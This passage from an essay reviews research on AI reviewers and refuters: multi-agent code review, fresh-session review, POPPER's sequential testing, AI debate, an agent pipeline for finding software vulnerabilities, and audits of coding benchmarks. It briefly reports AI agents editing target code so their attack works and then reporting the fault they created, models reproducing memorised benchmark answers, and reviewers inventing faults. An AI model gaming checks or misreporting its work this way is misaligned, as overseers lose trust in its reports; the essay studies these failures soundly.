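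Qiu and Gill looked at individual reviews to find out why. In one, the reviewer approved a change and the critic objected that it contained a fault, which Qiu and Gill later confirmed. The reviewer answered confidently but cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left the fault out. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, did report the fault. In another case, the reviewer listed one real fault and a few vague worries. The critic endorsed all of them and added a further speculation. The AI judge dismissed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

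Qiu and Gill then rewrote the instructions without changing the model or the number of agents. The critic now had to end with one of three verdicts: it agreed, it disagreed and cited code that contradicted the reviewer, or it had a concern it could not yet support. A reviewer that received an unsupported concern had to find code that confirmed or refuted it, and could not drop it just because the critic had called it speculative. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest score of all the methods.

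This result is encouraging, but Qiu and Gill tested the new instructions on the same 100 changes that had exposed the fault. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the instructions to those changes, and only a test on new changes could show how much. The lead over two separate reviewers is 0.03, and Qiu and Gill give no margin of error for it.

The revision required evidence, but it also required the reviewer to keep every finding that the critic accepted and to include any missed fault that the critic named. The last requirement alone could have saved the fault that the critic gave up on. Qiu and Gill would have to test the requirements one at a time to find out whether cited evidence made the difference.

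The first version also ran on 500 real software problems from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for an agent working alone, and used about four and a half times as much text as the lone agent. In one case, the critic steered the agent from a symptom to the cause of a fault in a plotting library. In another, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and the critic did not dismiss the question as irrelevant. The main agent then rewrote unrelated code, and its solution failed the tests. An agent working alone had solved that problem with a shorter change.

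### Reviewing in a fresh session

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation can still see the instructions and reasoning that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews its work better in a new session that contains only the finished work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts in Korean, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

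| Review | F1 | Significance of the difference from a fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 0.286 | – |
| Same session, one review | 0.271 | p = 0.26 |
| New session, with the original request | 0.238 | p = 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | 0.217 | p = 0.004 |

The fresh session's lead is statistically significant only over a second review in the same session. The first version of Song's paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. When Song rechecked the records, he found that the fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs. He also found that 92% of the findings in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He left that run out because he could not confirm that the findings were real model output. The same-session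 reviewer had done badly in that run, and including it would make all three differences significant.

The remaining result has a weakness too, because the comparison changes the language as well as the context. The fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. A program matched the findings to a Korean list of errors, which may have disadvantaged the English reviews.

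Song cites a more direct test of whether models judge their own work leniently. In 2026, Tsui gave 14 models errors that appeared either in their own earlier output or in outside text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. A fresh session may help partly because the model no longer treats the work as its own.

### Adding a different model

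*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) tested models from other companies as reviewers of the same 30 pieces of work. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 0.323, not significantly higher than the 0.286 the original model scored in a fresh session. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.240 when it received the original request along with the work.

The two stronger reviewers found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%), significantly fewer than the mixed pair (p = 0.006). However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, and that difference could be due to chance, so the benefit may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

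These numbers can also be used to check the method of estimating unfound objections from the overlap between two teams. From 56 and 64 findings with 35 in common, the method predicts 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, but 150 had been planted. Both models tended to find the same easy errors. Together they found 85, so a manager who relied on the estimate would have thought 17 were left when there were 65.

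Claude scored higher on code, and the outside models scored higher on documents. Only the outside models wrongly reported that a tool or feature did not exist, presumably because it was missing from their training data. Song's automatic sorting attributed about 9% of the outside models' false findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were claims that a tool or feature did not exist.

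Reviewers that used a different model also differed in ability and in the software that ran them. Some of the outside reviewers saw the original request, while Claude's fresh sessions did not. Song lists these differences and concludes that none of his comparisons isolates the effect of using a different model.

### More rounds or more reviewers

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer does better with a second look. After a first review, the reviewer wrote questions, a separate session answered them on the author's behalf, and a new reviewer examined the work again. Other versions left out the answers, or had two reviewers work separately and kept everything either of them found. Every number except F1 is an average per piece of work, and each piece had five planted errors.

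| Arrangement | Planted errors found | False findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second round with the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Two separate reviews, all findings kept | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

Song used a more generous matching program here, so these scores are higher than in his other two papers. A second round with questions and answers found slightly more real errors but also produced 62% more false findings. Song suggests that reviewers who have already reported the obvious errors are under pressure to report something, and invent faults. Some also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the work. In his October paper he writes that the extra rounds did not improve recall, but in the original figures recall rose from 0.53 to 0.61.

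He concludes that one round is best, and that anyone with a larger budget should run several reviews in parallel. When he ran three separate reviews and kept only the findings that appeared in at least two, F1 was 0.393, the highest in the study.

Separate reviews therefore produced both the best and the worst score, and the rule for combining them explains much of the difference. The one-objection rule keeps every finding, while majority rule keeps only those that two of three reviewers report. Song also counted repeated reports of the same error as mistakes, although anyone merging two lists would delete the repeats. By a rough calculation from the averages, removing that penalty narrows the gap between one review and two from 0.11 to 0.06.

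### POPPER and repeated attempts

A refuter who runs many tests will eventually get a striking result by chance. If an agent runs ten independent tests of a false claim, each with a 5% chance of wrongly supporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system that controls this risk. They named it POPPER after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories.

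POPPER tests a claim by trying to refute its opposite. To check whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune system protein, it starts from the null hypothesis that the gene does not. One AI agent designs an experiment whose result should be unremarkable if the null hypothesis is true, and another runs it on existing data. The experiment produces a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

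The system then converts each p-value *p* into an e-value, using the formula

e = κ × *p*^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 / √*p*. A p-value of 1 becomes 0.5, and a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 50. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false pass. For a 5% chance, the product has to reach 20.

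The limit works because an e-value averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If each new e-value averages at most 1 whatever happened in the earlier tests, their product does too. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise its average would be higher than 1. The agents can therefore check the running product after each test and stop at any point.

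| Test of the ZAP70 claim | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Does its protein interact physically with the interleukin-2 system? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Is it active in the same tissues as related genes? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect the system? | No result | – |
| Do rare variants go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

After the fourth test the product passes 20, and POPPER would accept the claim. (The three e-values multiply to about 61, twice the published total, which fits if the failed test counted as a p-value of 1.) The first test lowered the total, so the agents could not ignore an unhelpful result.

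The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The agents must choose each test without seeing the data it will use, and the decision to stop must depend only on results they already have. A careful programmer can enforce both. The third assumption, that the smaller hypothesis in every test is true whenever the null hypothesis is true, is the hardest to guarantee. The tissue test may not meet this condition, because ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in certain immune cells. Tissues that contain many of these cells will show high levels of both even if neither affects the other. A low p-value would then reflect a real correlation but would not be evidence that one affects the other. POPPER has another AI model check each test for relevance, so the guarantee depends on that model's judgement.

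Huang and colleagues report that POPPER controlled false acceptances in six fields and matched nine specialists in biology and statistics in about a tenth of the time. It does not limit false rejections, since a true claim stays unconfirmed if the agents cannot devise a good test. POPPER also never looks for direct evidence against the claim, whereas a refuter of the claim itself would.

### Debate before a judge

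The critic in Adversarial Review could end an argument by giving in. In a different design, two AI debaters must defend opposite answers to the end, and a separate judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so an honest debater would usually win. In a small demonstration, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two opposed agents chose them.

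In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models. Two models argued about the right answer to a question on a story that they could read but the judge could not, and they could support their arguments with verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. The debates also gave judges passages from the story, so these comparisons combine the effect of opposition with the effect of extra information.

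Results from 2025 on AI debate are mixed. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) cites a paper by Rahman and colleagues whose title states a favourable conclusion, *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims*. Agarwal and Khanna had one agent state a true answer calmly while another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. According to Wynn and colleagues, the AI judge often chose the false answer and was very sure of it. The debate lasted only one round, and the two sides differed in tone as well as in truth. The judge might have been harder to fool if it had been given quotations to check.

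The judge can also make errors unrelated to the arguments. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, one of the more accurate AI judges reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Organisations using an AI judge should therefore run each debate in both orders and treat a changed verdict as undecided. The judge should also not be closely related to either debater, or it may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

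### What each comparison changed

A test isolates the instruction to refute only if everything else stays the same.

| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote or minority veto among AI judges | Only the rule for combining verdicts |
| Vote or multi-agent debate | Contact between agents, and extra rounds |
| Ordinary debate or debate with a promised payoff | Only the instructions, but they asked for correct answers, not refutation |
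| One reviewer or a reviewer with a critic | The task, contact and number of agents |
| First or revised Adversarial Review | Several instructions to both the reviewer and the critic |
| Same session or fresh session | Context, the language of the review and, in some cases, sight of the request |
| Same model or a different one | The model, its ability and its software |
| One review or several | The number of reviews, and what later reviewers saw |
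| Judge alone or judge with debaters | The number of agents, and the information that reached the judge |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the instruction to refute. The revision of Adversarial Review comes closest, because it kept the same model and number of agents. But the critic was already assigned to challenge the review in the first version, and the revision changed how it had to support an objection.

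Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with few resources by giving one model the same set of claims in fresh sessions. In half the sessions they would ask whether the claim is true, and in the other half they would ask for the best reason it is false. The set would need to include true claims, because an AI refuter, like the auditors who judged negatively worded statements, might become more suspicious of every claim.

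## AI refuters in a search for software defects

The tests of AI reviewers so far mostly scored them against an answer key. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) instead used AI refuters in a 31-day search for unknown defects in targets that included cryptography libraries, compilers and the official C++ standard. He worked alone, alongside a full-time job, and sent the findings that survived to the people responsible for the software. These outsiders' decisions are good evidence that particular flaws were real, but the study is a case report with no comparison group.

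### The cost of a false report

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could exploit. Anyone can report one to a program's maintainers, who are often volunteers if the project is open source. An AI model can write a convincing report in minutes, but the maintainers then have to read the code, try to reproduce the problem and decide whether it matters.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he estimates that each report takes hours to days of work. He also quotes a calculation by the company Contrast Security about an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000.

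In January 2026, ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reported that curl had received 20 vulnerability reports since the start of the year, none of which described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February. According to Agarwal, AI submissions had reduced the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities to below 5%.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the share of curl reports confirmed was back to 15 or 16%, but reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. In October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), he called invented reports "practically gone" from curl. Other organisations still struggle. GitHub now requires a working demonstration with each report, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Google's reviewers could not keep up with automated submissions,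 according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

### One candidate, four stages

Agarwal's procedure is meant to remove false findings before a maintainer sees them. It starts with at least three AI agents that search different parts of a program using different background material, such as past flaws or recently edited code. Each agent must also explain why its own findings might be harmless.

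Suppose one of them reports that a program for opening pictures trusts a length written in the picture file, so a file with a false length could crash it. (The example is invented, but the steps are Agarwal's.)

In Stage A, one agent argues that the flaw is real and two argue that it is not. The opponents see only the claim, so the supporter's reasoning cannot sway them. For example, one might find an earlier line of code that rejects false lengths. The candidate fails if either opponent offers a refutation based on the code, or if the supporter cannot describe a plausible attack.

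Stage B has two supporters and three opponents. One opponent reads a full summary of the case, another sees only the claim, and the third, which runs on a more powerful model, gets a selective summary. Agarwal gives more weight to a newcomer that reaches a different conclusion than to agreement among agents that have read the same arguments.

In Stage C, an agent runs the program on the faulty file and checks whether it crashes. Opponents also challenge the severity rating, which they lowered in eight of the nine cases Agarwal measured. A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can move on provisionally, but the rules forbid reporting it without practical confirmation.

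In Stage D, a critic from another model family gets a short summary and a few places in the code to start from. If it refutes part of the claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage. Agarwal then reviews the remaining candidates and decides what to report.

The critic from another model family rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages. In one campaign, it also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that agents from the first family had approved. As in other tests that add a second model, some of this benefit may come from the critic's ability rather than its different training.

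### What the rejection rates mean

The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%, leaving about 36. Agarwal estimates that Stage A removed 63% of the candidates and Stage B removed 42% of the rest. That would leave about 37 and almost none for the last two stages to reject, but the critic in Stage D alone rejected about five. The figures are inconsistent because some campaigns added new candidates partway through, and Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, without a second person checking his assignments.

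Two later campaigns used the settled procedure, one on the colour-management library lcms2 and the other on the cryptography library wolfSSL. Across both, the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%). With so few candidates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93%.

Neither percentage measures accuracy, because reviewers can also reject real flaws. If 30 of the 36 surviving candidates were real flaws and the 135 rejected candidates included two more, the procedure kept 94% of the real flaws. If the rejected candidates included 20 real flaws, it kept 60%, though the rejection rate would still be 79%.

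To find out, someone would have to re-examine the rejected candidates. Even if they thoroughly checked a random 30 of the 135 and found no real flaws, the rest could plausibly include as many as 11.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) re-examined flaw reports that AI models had rejected. In their study, 24 combinations of AI model and software searched a real program for flaws, then checked their own findings in a separate session. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. Later review judged 680 true, 541 false and 11 uncertain.

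Many of the 680 were duplicates of findings that the same model had kept, so discarding them lost no real flaws. Without the duplicates, the models had discarded 455 real findings and kept 3,979, counting a flaw once for each run that found it. The models therefore lost about a tenth of their real findings by checking their own work. These numbers are not exact, because the later review also relied partly on AI models.

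Rejection rates also depend on the quality of the candidates. Agarwal used the same general procedure on the C++ standard as on the security candidates. About 20 of the 23 C++ candidates held up, nearly all of them small editorial mistakes, compared with only about a fifth of the security candidates.

*Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a similar effect over time. One AI agent looks for flaws in Cloudflare's own code, and a second tries to disprove each finding. As the first agent received better background information, the share of findings the second rejected fell from 40% to 11%. The findings had probably improved, though the rate would also have fallen if the second agent had become too lenient. A high rejection rate is therefore not evidence that the system is accurate.

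By June, about 12,057 of Cloudflare's 20,799 raw candidates had survived. A different model then reviewed them together with findings from another system and removed duplicates, low-risk findings and findings that belonged elsewhere, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on. Cloudflare does not claim a rate of missed flaws, because nobody has a list of every real flaw in its code and repeated searches still find new ones.

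An earlier post from Cloudflare reports more false findings in programs in languages such as C and C++, which give programmers direct control of memory. Agarwal's security work was mostly on C and C++, so an equally strict procedure might reject fewer candidates in other languages.

### Two unanimous errors

Agarwal's first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, produced a convincing but false report of a flaw. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn about an encrypted message by sending altered versions and watching how the software responded. All ten agents assigned to review the report, including a more powerful one acting as arbiter, confirmed it.

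Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then built the library and ran three test cases. The attack required two kinds of wrong guess to produce different responses, but both produced the same response, so the flaw did not exist. The reviewers had all assumed that something true of the original message was also true of the altered versions.

Agarwal writes in his introduction and conclusion that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but his detailed account supports a count of ten. More than 80 agents worked on the whole campaign, and ten reviewed this candidate and confirmed it. Because language models often make the same mistakes, those ten confirmations amount to far fewer than ten independent opinions.

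Some of the agents that endorsed the reported flaw had been told to refute it, so that instruction did not prevent the error. This happened before Agarwal settled on his procedure, and it is why he made the practical test mandatory.

In the lcms2 campaign, the agents made the opposite mistake and unanimously recommended against reporting a real flaw, because triggering it seemed to require a file too large for an attacker to deliver. The flaw was kept only because Agarwal overrode them and because another agent, assigned to search for other inputs, found a file of a few kilobytes that triggered it. The flaw now has an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

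Every stage helps filter out false candidates, but only the human operator could restore a real one that the agents had rejected. Letting a few objections stop a claim usually carries this risk. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that tries to reinstate any candidate the others reject unanimously, but he has not tested this.

Fresh reviewers sometimes caught mistakes that other agents shared. In the wolfSSL campaign, three agents misread the same specification in the same way, and a fourth that had not seen their work caught the error. The fourth agent also ran on a more powerful model, so its fresh view may not be why it caught the error.

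Agarwal concludes that unanimous agreement by itself should not raise confidence. His cases show that it can be badly wrong, but he does not report how often unanimous verdicts were right. If the agents had also agreed in rejecting 100 candidates that were in fact false, their agreement would still be useful evidence.

### What a practical test can settle

The OpenSSL test succeeded because it checked an assumption all the reviewers shared. Another agent reading the same code might have repeated their mistake, but running the library produced evidence that none of the reviewers had. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) also recommends running software to filter out false findings, but warns that a discarded suspicion could turn out to be a critical vulnerability. This could have happened with lcms2, where a test with the wrong input would have found nothing.

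A test can also wrongly confirm a flaw. One test in the wolfSSL campaign picked up an effect of its own calculations rather than a leak from the library. In response, Agarwal added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour, so even the settled procedure was still changing. Cloudflare has seen agents edit a program to make their attack work and then report the fault they had created. It now requires every test to run on the original code.

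Other disputes are about what the software is supposed to do. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a report produced with Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one, of low severity, and classified another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation. Running curl would probably not have exposed these false positives, since the software may behave just as described in the report.

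Several of Agarwal's agents made a similar mistake with the C++ standard. They confirmed a defect that was actually a deliberate design decision, recorded only in a list of changes between drafts. A reviewer needs the right documents to catch such an error, and a critic who sees only the claim may not have them.

### Which part of the procedure helped

Agarwal lists four CVEs (numbered entries in the catalogue of known vulnerabilities) and eight other security fixes that maintainers accepted, though the status of two is disputed. He paid about $250 for the AI models, not counting his own time. These results show that the search found real flaws, but he does not say what share of all the reports he sent were accepted. He also made important choices himself, such as which programs to search, and says that the agents discovered no vulnerability on their own.

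Agarwal points out that the first OpenSSL campaign produced no CVEs from more than 80 agents, while a campaign on a file-system library called libfuse produced two from about 15 agents. This comparison is weak evidence about the procedure because the libraries differ, Agarwal may have become better at the work, and the libfuse campaign also took place before he had settled on the four stages. He acknowledges that he cannot separate these explanations. He also never removed one component at a time to see what it contributed, and he did not measure how many real flaws the agents missed.

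Nobody seems to have published a replication as of October 2026, but *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that Agarwal's work lacks, on a different system. An AI agent looked for vulnerabilities in a deliberately flawed practice website, and a second model checked each finding before it went into the final report. Moutesidis fixed the design and statistical tests in advance, then ran the system ten times with the checking stage and ten times without it.

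In the median run, 47% of the reported findings were true with the check and 35% without it (p = 0.009). Another 40 runs, on two practice targets, separated the effect of the second model from that of the fixed rules for applying its verdicts. The rules alone removed no false findings, so the second model accounted for nearly all of the filtering.

| What the full system did in the 40-run study | Result |
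|---|---|
| True findings kept | 76 of 81 (93.8%) |
| False findings caught | 22.6% |
| Lowest plausible share of true findings kept (one-sided 95% bound) | 87.5% |

Moutesidis had said beforehand that the bound should be at least 90%, and the system did not meet that standard. It lost five real findings, one of them because the software had blacked out private data in the evidence, including the words the checker needed to quote.

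The check therefore made reports cleaner, but it removed some real findings and missed most of the false ones. These results are provisional because AI models from the same family as the agent decided which findings were true, and a planned human check had not yet taken place. The checker was also told to assess each finding against its evidence, which is closer to grading than to refutation, so the study does not show whether telling it to refute findings would work better.

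Agarwal has published his working rules and plans to release some of his records once the software flaws they describe are public. Other researchers could then rerun the procedure on the same candidates with one stage removed.

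## Adversarial challenge in the evaluation of AI systems

A maintainer who doubts a report of a software defect can often check it by running the program. A customer who reads that a new AI model solves four out of five coding problems, or that it is safe to release, has no equally quick way to check. Outsiders can challenge a benchmark score fairly directly if they can read the problems. But safety claims rest partly on records that only the developer holds, so the developer usually decides who can see them.

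### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies have widely used to report progress, works like the invented coding benchmark described earlier. Its 500 problems come from real faults that programmers fixed in open-source Python projects. The model tries to repair each fault without seeing the tests that will check its work. Some tests fail on the unrepaired code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that the repair has not broken anything else.

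OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version. Three experts judged each problem independently. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the small gain was due to the models or the problems.

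OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which is 82 of the 138:

- 49 had tests that were too narrow, because they insisted on one way of writing the repair;
- 26 had tests that were too wide, because they checked for things the description never asked for;
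- 7 had other faults.

In one narrow case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In one of the wide cases, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once. The tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

In 2024, experts approved all 82 of these problems, with three reviewing each problem independently. If the 2026 audit is right, the experts wrongly approved at least 82 of the 500 problems they accepted. The 2026 auditors started with better evidence, because a capable model had repeatedly failed every problem on their list.

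### A rate from selected problems

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3 struggled with them, and models struggle with problems that have unfair tests. The 59.4% fault rate among them is therefore weak evidence of how common such faults are in the full set. The audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty, because the other 362 got no comparable review.

The selection also skews the audit towards tests that reject correct repairs. Such tests make models fail, so the problems that have them will tend to be among the 138. Problems whose tests accept bad repairs will mostly be among the 362, because models pass them. An audit of failures can therefore show that a benchmark understates what models can do, but it will miss most of the faults that make a benchmark overstate it.

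OpenAI could estimate the overall rate of faulty problems by drawing 100 of the 362 problems at random and mixing them with some of the 138, so that the engineers would not know which group a problem came from. If 10 of the 100 were faulty, the estimate for the whole set would be 82 + 36 = 118 problems, or about 24%.

The faulty problems also set a rough upper limit on legitimate scores. If nobody could solve the 82 from their descriptions alone, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that scores higher probably has information that is missing from the descriptions.

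### Leaked answers

OpenAI found signs of such knowledge in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name and the approximate software release that introduced it.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the description, tests and correct fix for every problem, and up to 15 turns to find out what each model had memorized. It could have given away the answers by accident, so OpenAI had an AI judge check the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the published examples.

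Each of the three models sometimes reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier, the same test the refuter used in the invented benchmark example.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training data, and it stopped reporting the scores. This conclusion goes further than the published evidence. The questioning shows that each model's training data included some of the problems, but OpenAI does not report how many problems leaked or how the models would score without them.

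### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation because of the results, which it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents that could read the code and run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks broken. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken. The engineers had to form their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and they passed disagreements on for further review.

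| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems that engineers reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Faulty, according to the engineers | 82 | 249 |
| Share of the reviewed problems | 59% | 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 34% |

OpenAI's headline figures are not directly comparable, because the 59.4% for the old benchmark is a share of the reviewed problems, while the roughly 30% for the new one, SWE-Bench Pro, is a share of the whole set. The headline figures make the new benchmark look better, but as a share of the whole set, the old benchmark's figure is at least 16%. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because only SWE-Bench Pro went through a filter that covered every task.

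The estimate of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro could be too low or too high. It omits any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter cleared. It may also include sound tasks that the engineers wrongly called broken, but the rate of such errors is unknown because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks. Including some unflagged tasks in their review would have made it possible to measure that rate.

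Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. The engineers called 249 tasks broken, so even if the best models passed all 482 others, they must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes unexplained. A model may have guessed the hidden requirement or remembered the answer, or the fault may have been less serious than the engineers thought. Removing 30% of the tasks from the total is therefore not enough to correct a score.

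### Auditors with an interest in the result

OpenAI was not an independent auditor of SWE-bench Verified, because it had put the set together and sells models that are ranked on it. A developer benefits from finding that faulty tests caused its models' failures. However, some of the findings went against OpenAI's interests, since it reported leaked answers in its own model and retracted its advice about SWE-Bench Pro. It also published examples, so anyone can read the test that requires "get_annotation" and decide whether it is fair.

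Outside organisations have also challenged these benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, mainly to check that its own set-up worked. This supports the claim that the model gets those scores, but not the broader claim about its coding ability, because a faulty test gives the same wrong mark every time.

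Epoch AI, a research institute, corrected its own benchmark. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. The 42% is a share of the whole collection, so it does not have the selection problem of OpenAI's 59.4%, although any errors Epoch missed would make the true figure higher. Epoch knows the problems better than an outsider would. It also has a reputation to protect, and accepted some damage to it by publishing such a high error rate.

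### Can AI agents do research?

A research project has no answer key, so someone has to judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies based on unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and produced a paper on each research question. The people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers. The researchers repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

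Because the questions were unpublished, leaked answers probably did not help the agents. The judges had already worked on the same questions and knew where the difficulties were, so they were well placed to find faults. But people who have spent months on one approach may judge a paper that takes another too harshly. A fairer test would also use referees with no connection to the work, who would judge papers by people and by AI agents without knowing which was which.

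Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, both attempts would still fail one time in four. The study is therefore evidence that agents cannot do such research reliably, but not that they never can. Rejecting a paper is a form of grading, so a rejected paper may still contain correct results.

### Anthropic's claim that its model could not

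AI companies sometimes have to argue that a model lacks research ability. They worry that automated research could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with harmful goals could exploit it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". Its analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

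METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in 2026. According to the review, Anthropic's models did so well on most of the company's tests of their ability to work independently that the tests no longer measured much, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as 16 who each put it at 1%, but a 40% chance would not support a risk rating of "very low".

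METR also thought that the survey's wording might encourage employees to play down the model's abilities. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Because of its earlier experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people can judge such things well, regardless of the wording.

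Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also not contacted the other 11, so nobody would have found out if any of them had chosen the lowest answer because they misread the question.

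A further objection to the argument is that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for research in other fields without showing that AI would automate AI research first. Another is that Anthropic treated full automation as the danger point, although AI could speed up research enormously by running every experiment while people still chose the direction.

METR rated the main steps of the argument separately.

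| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

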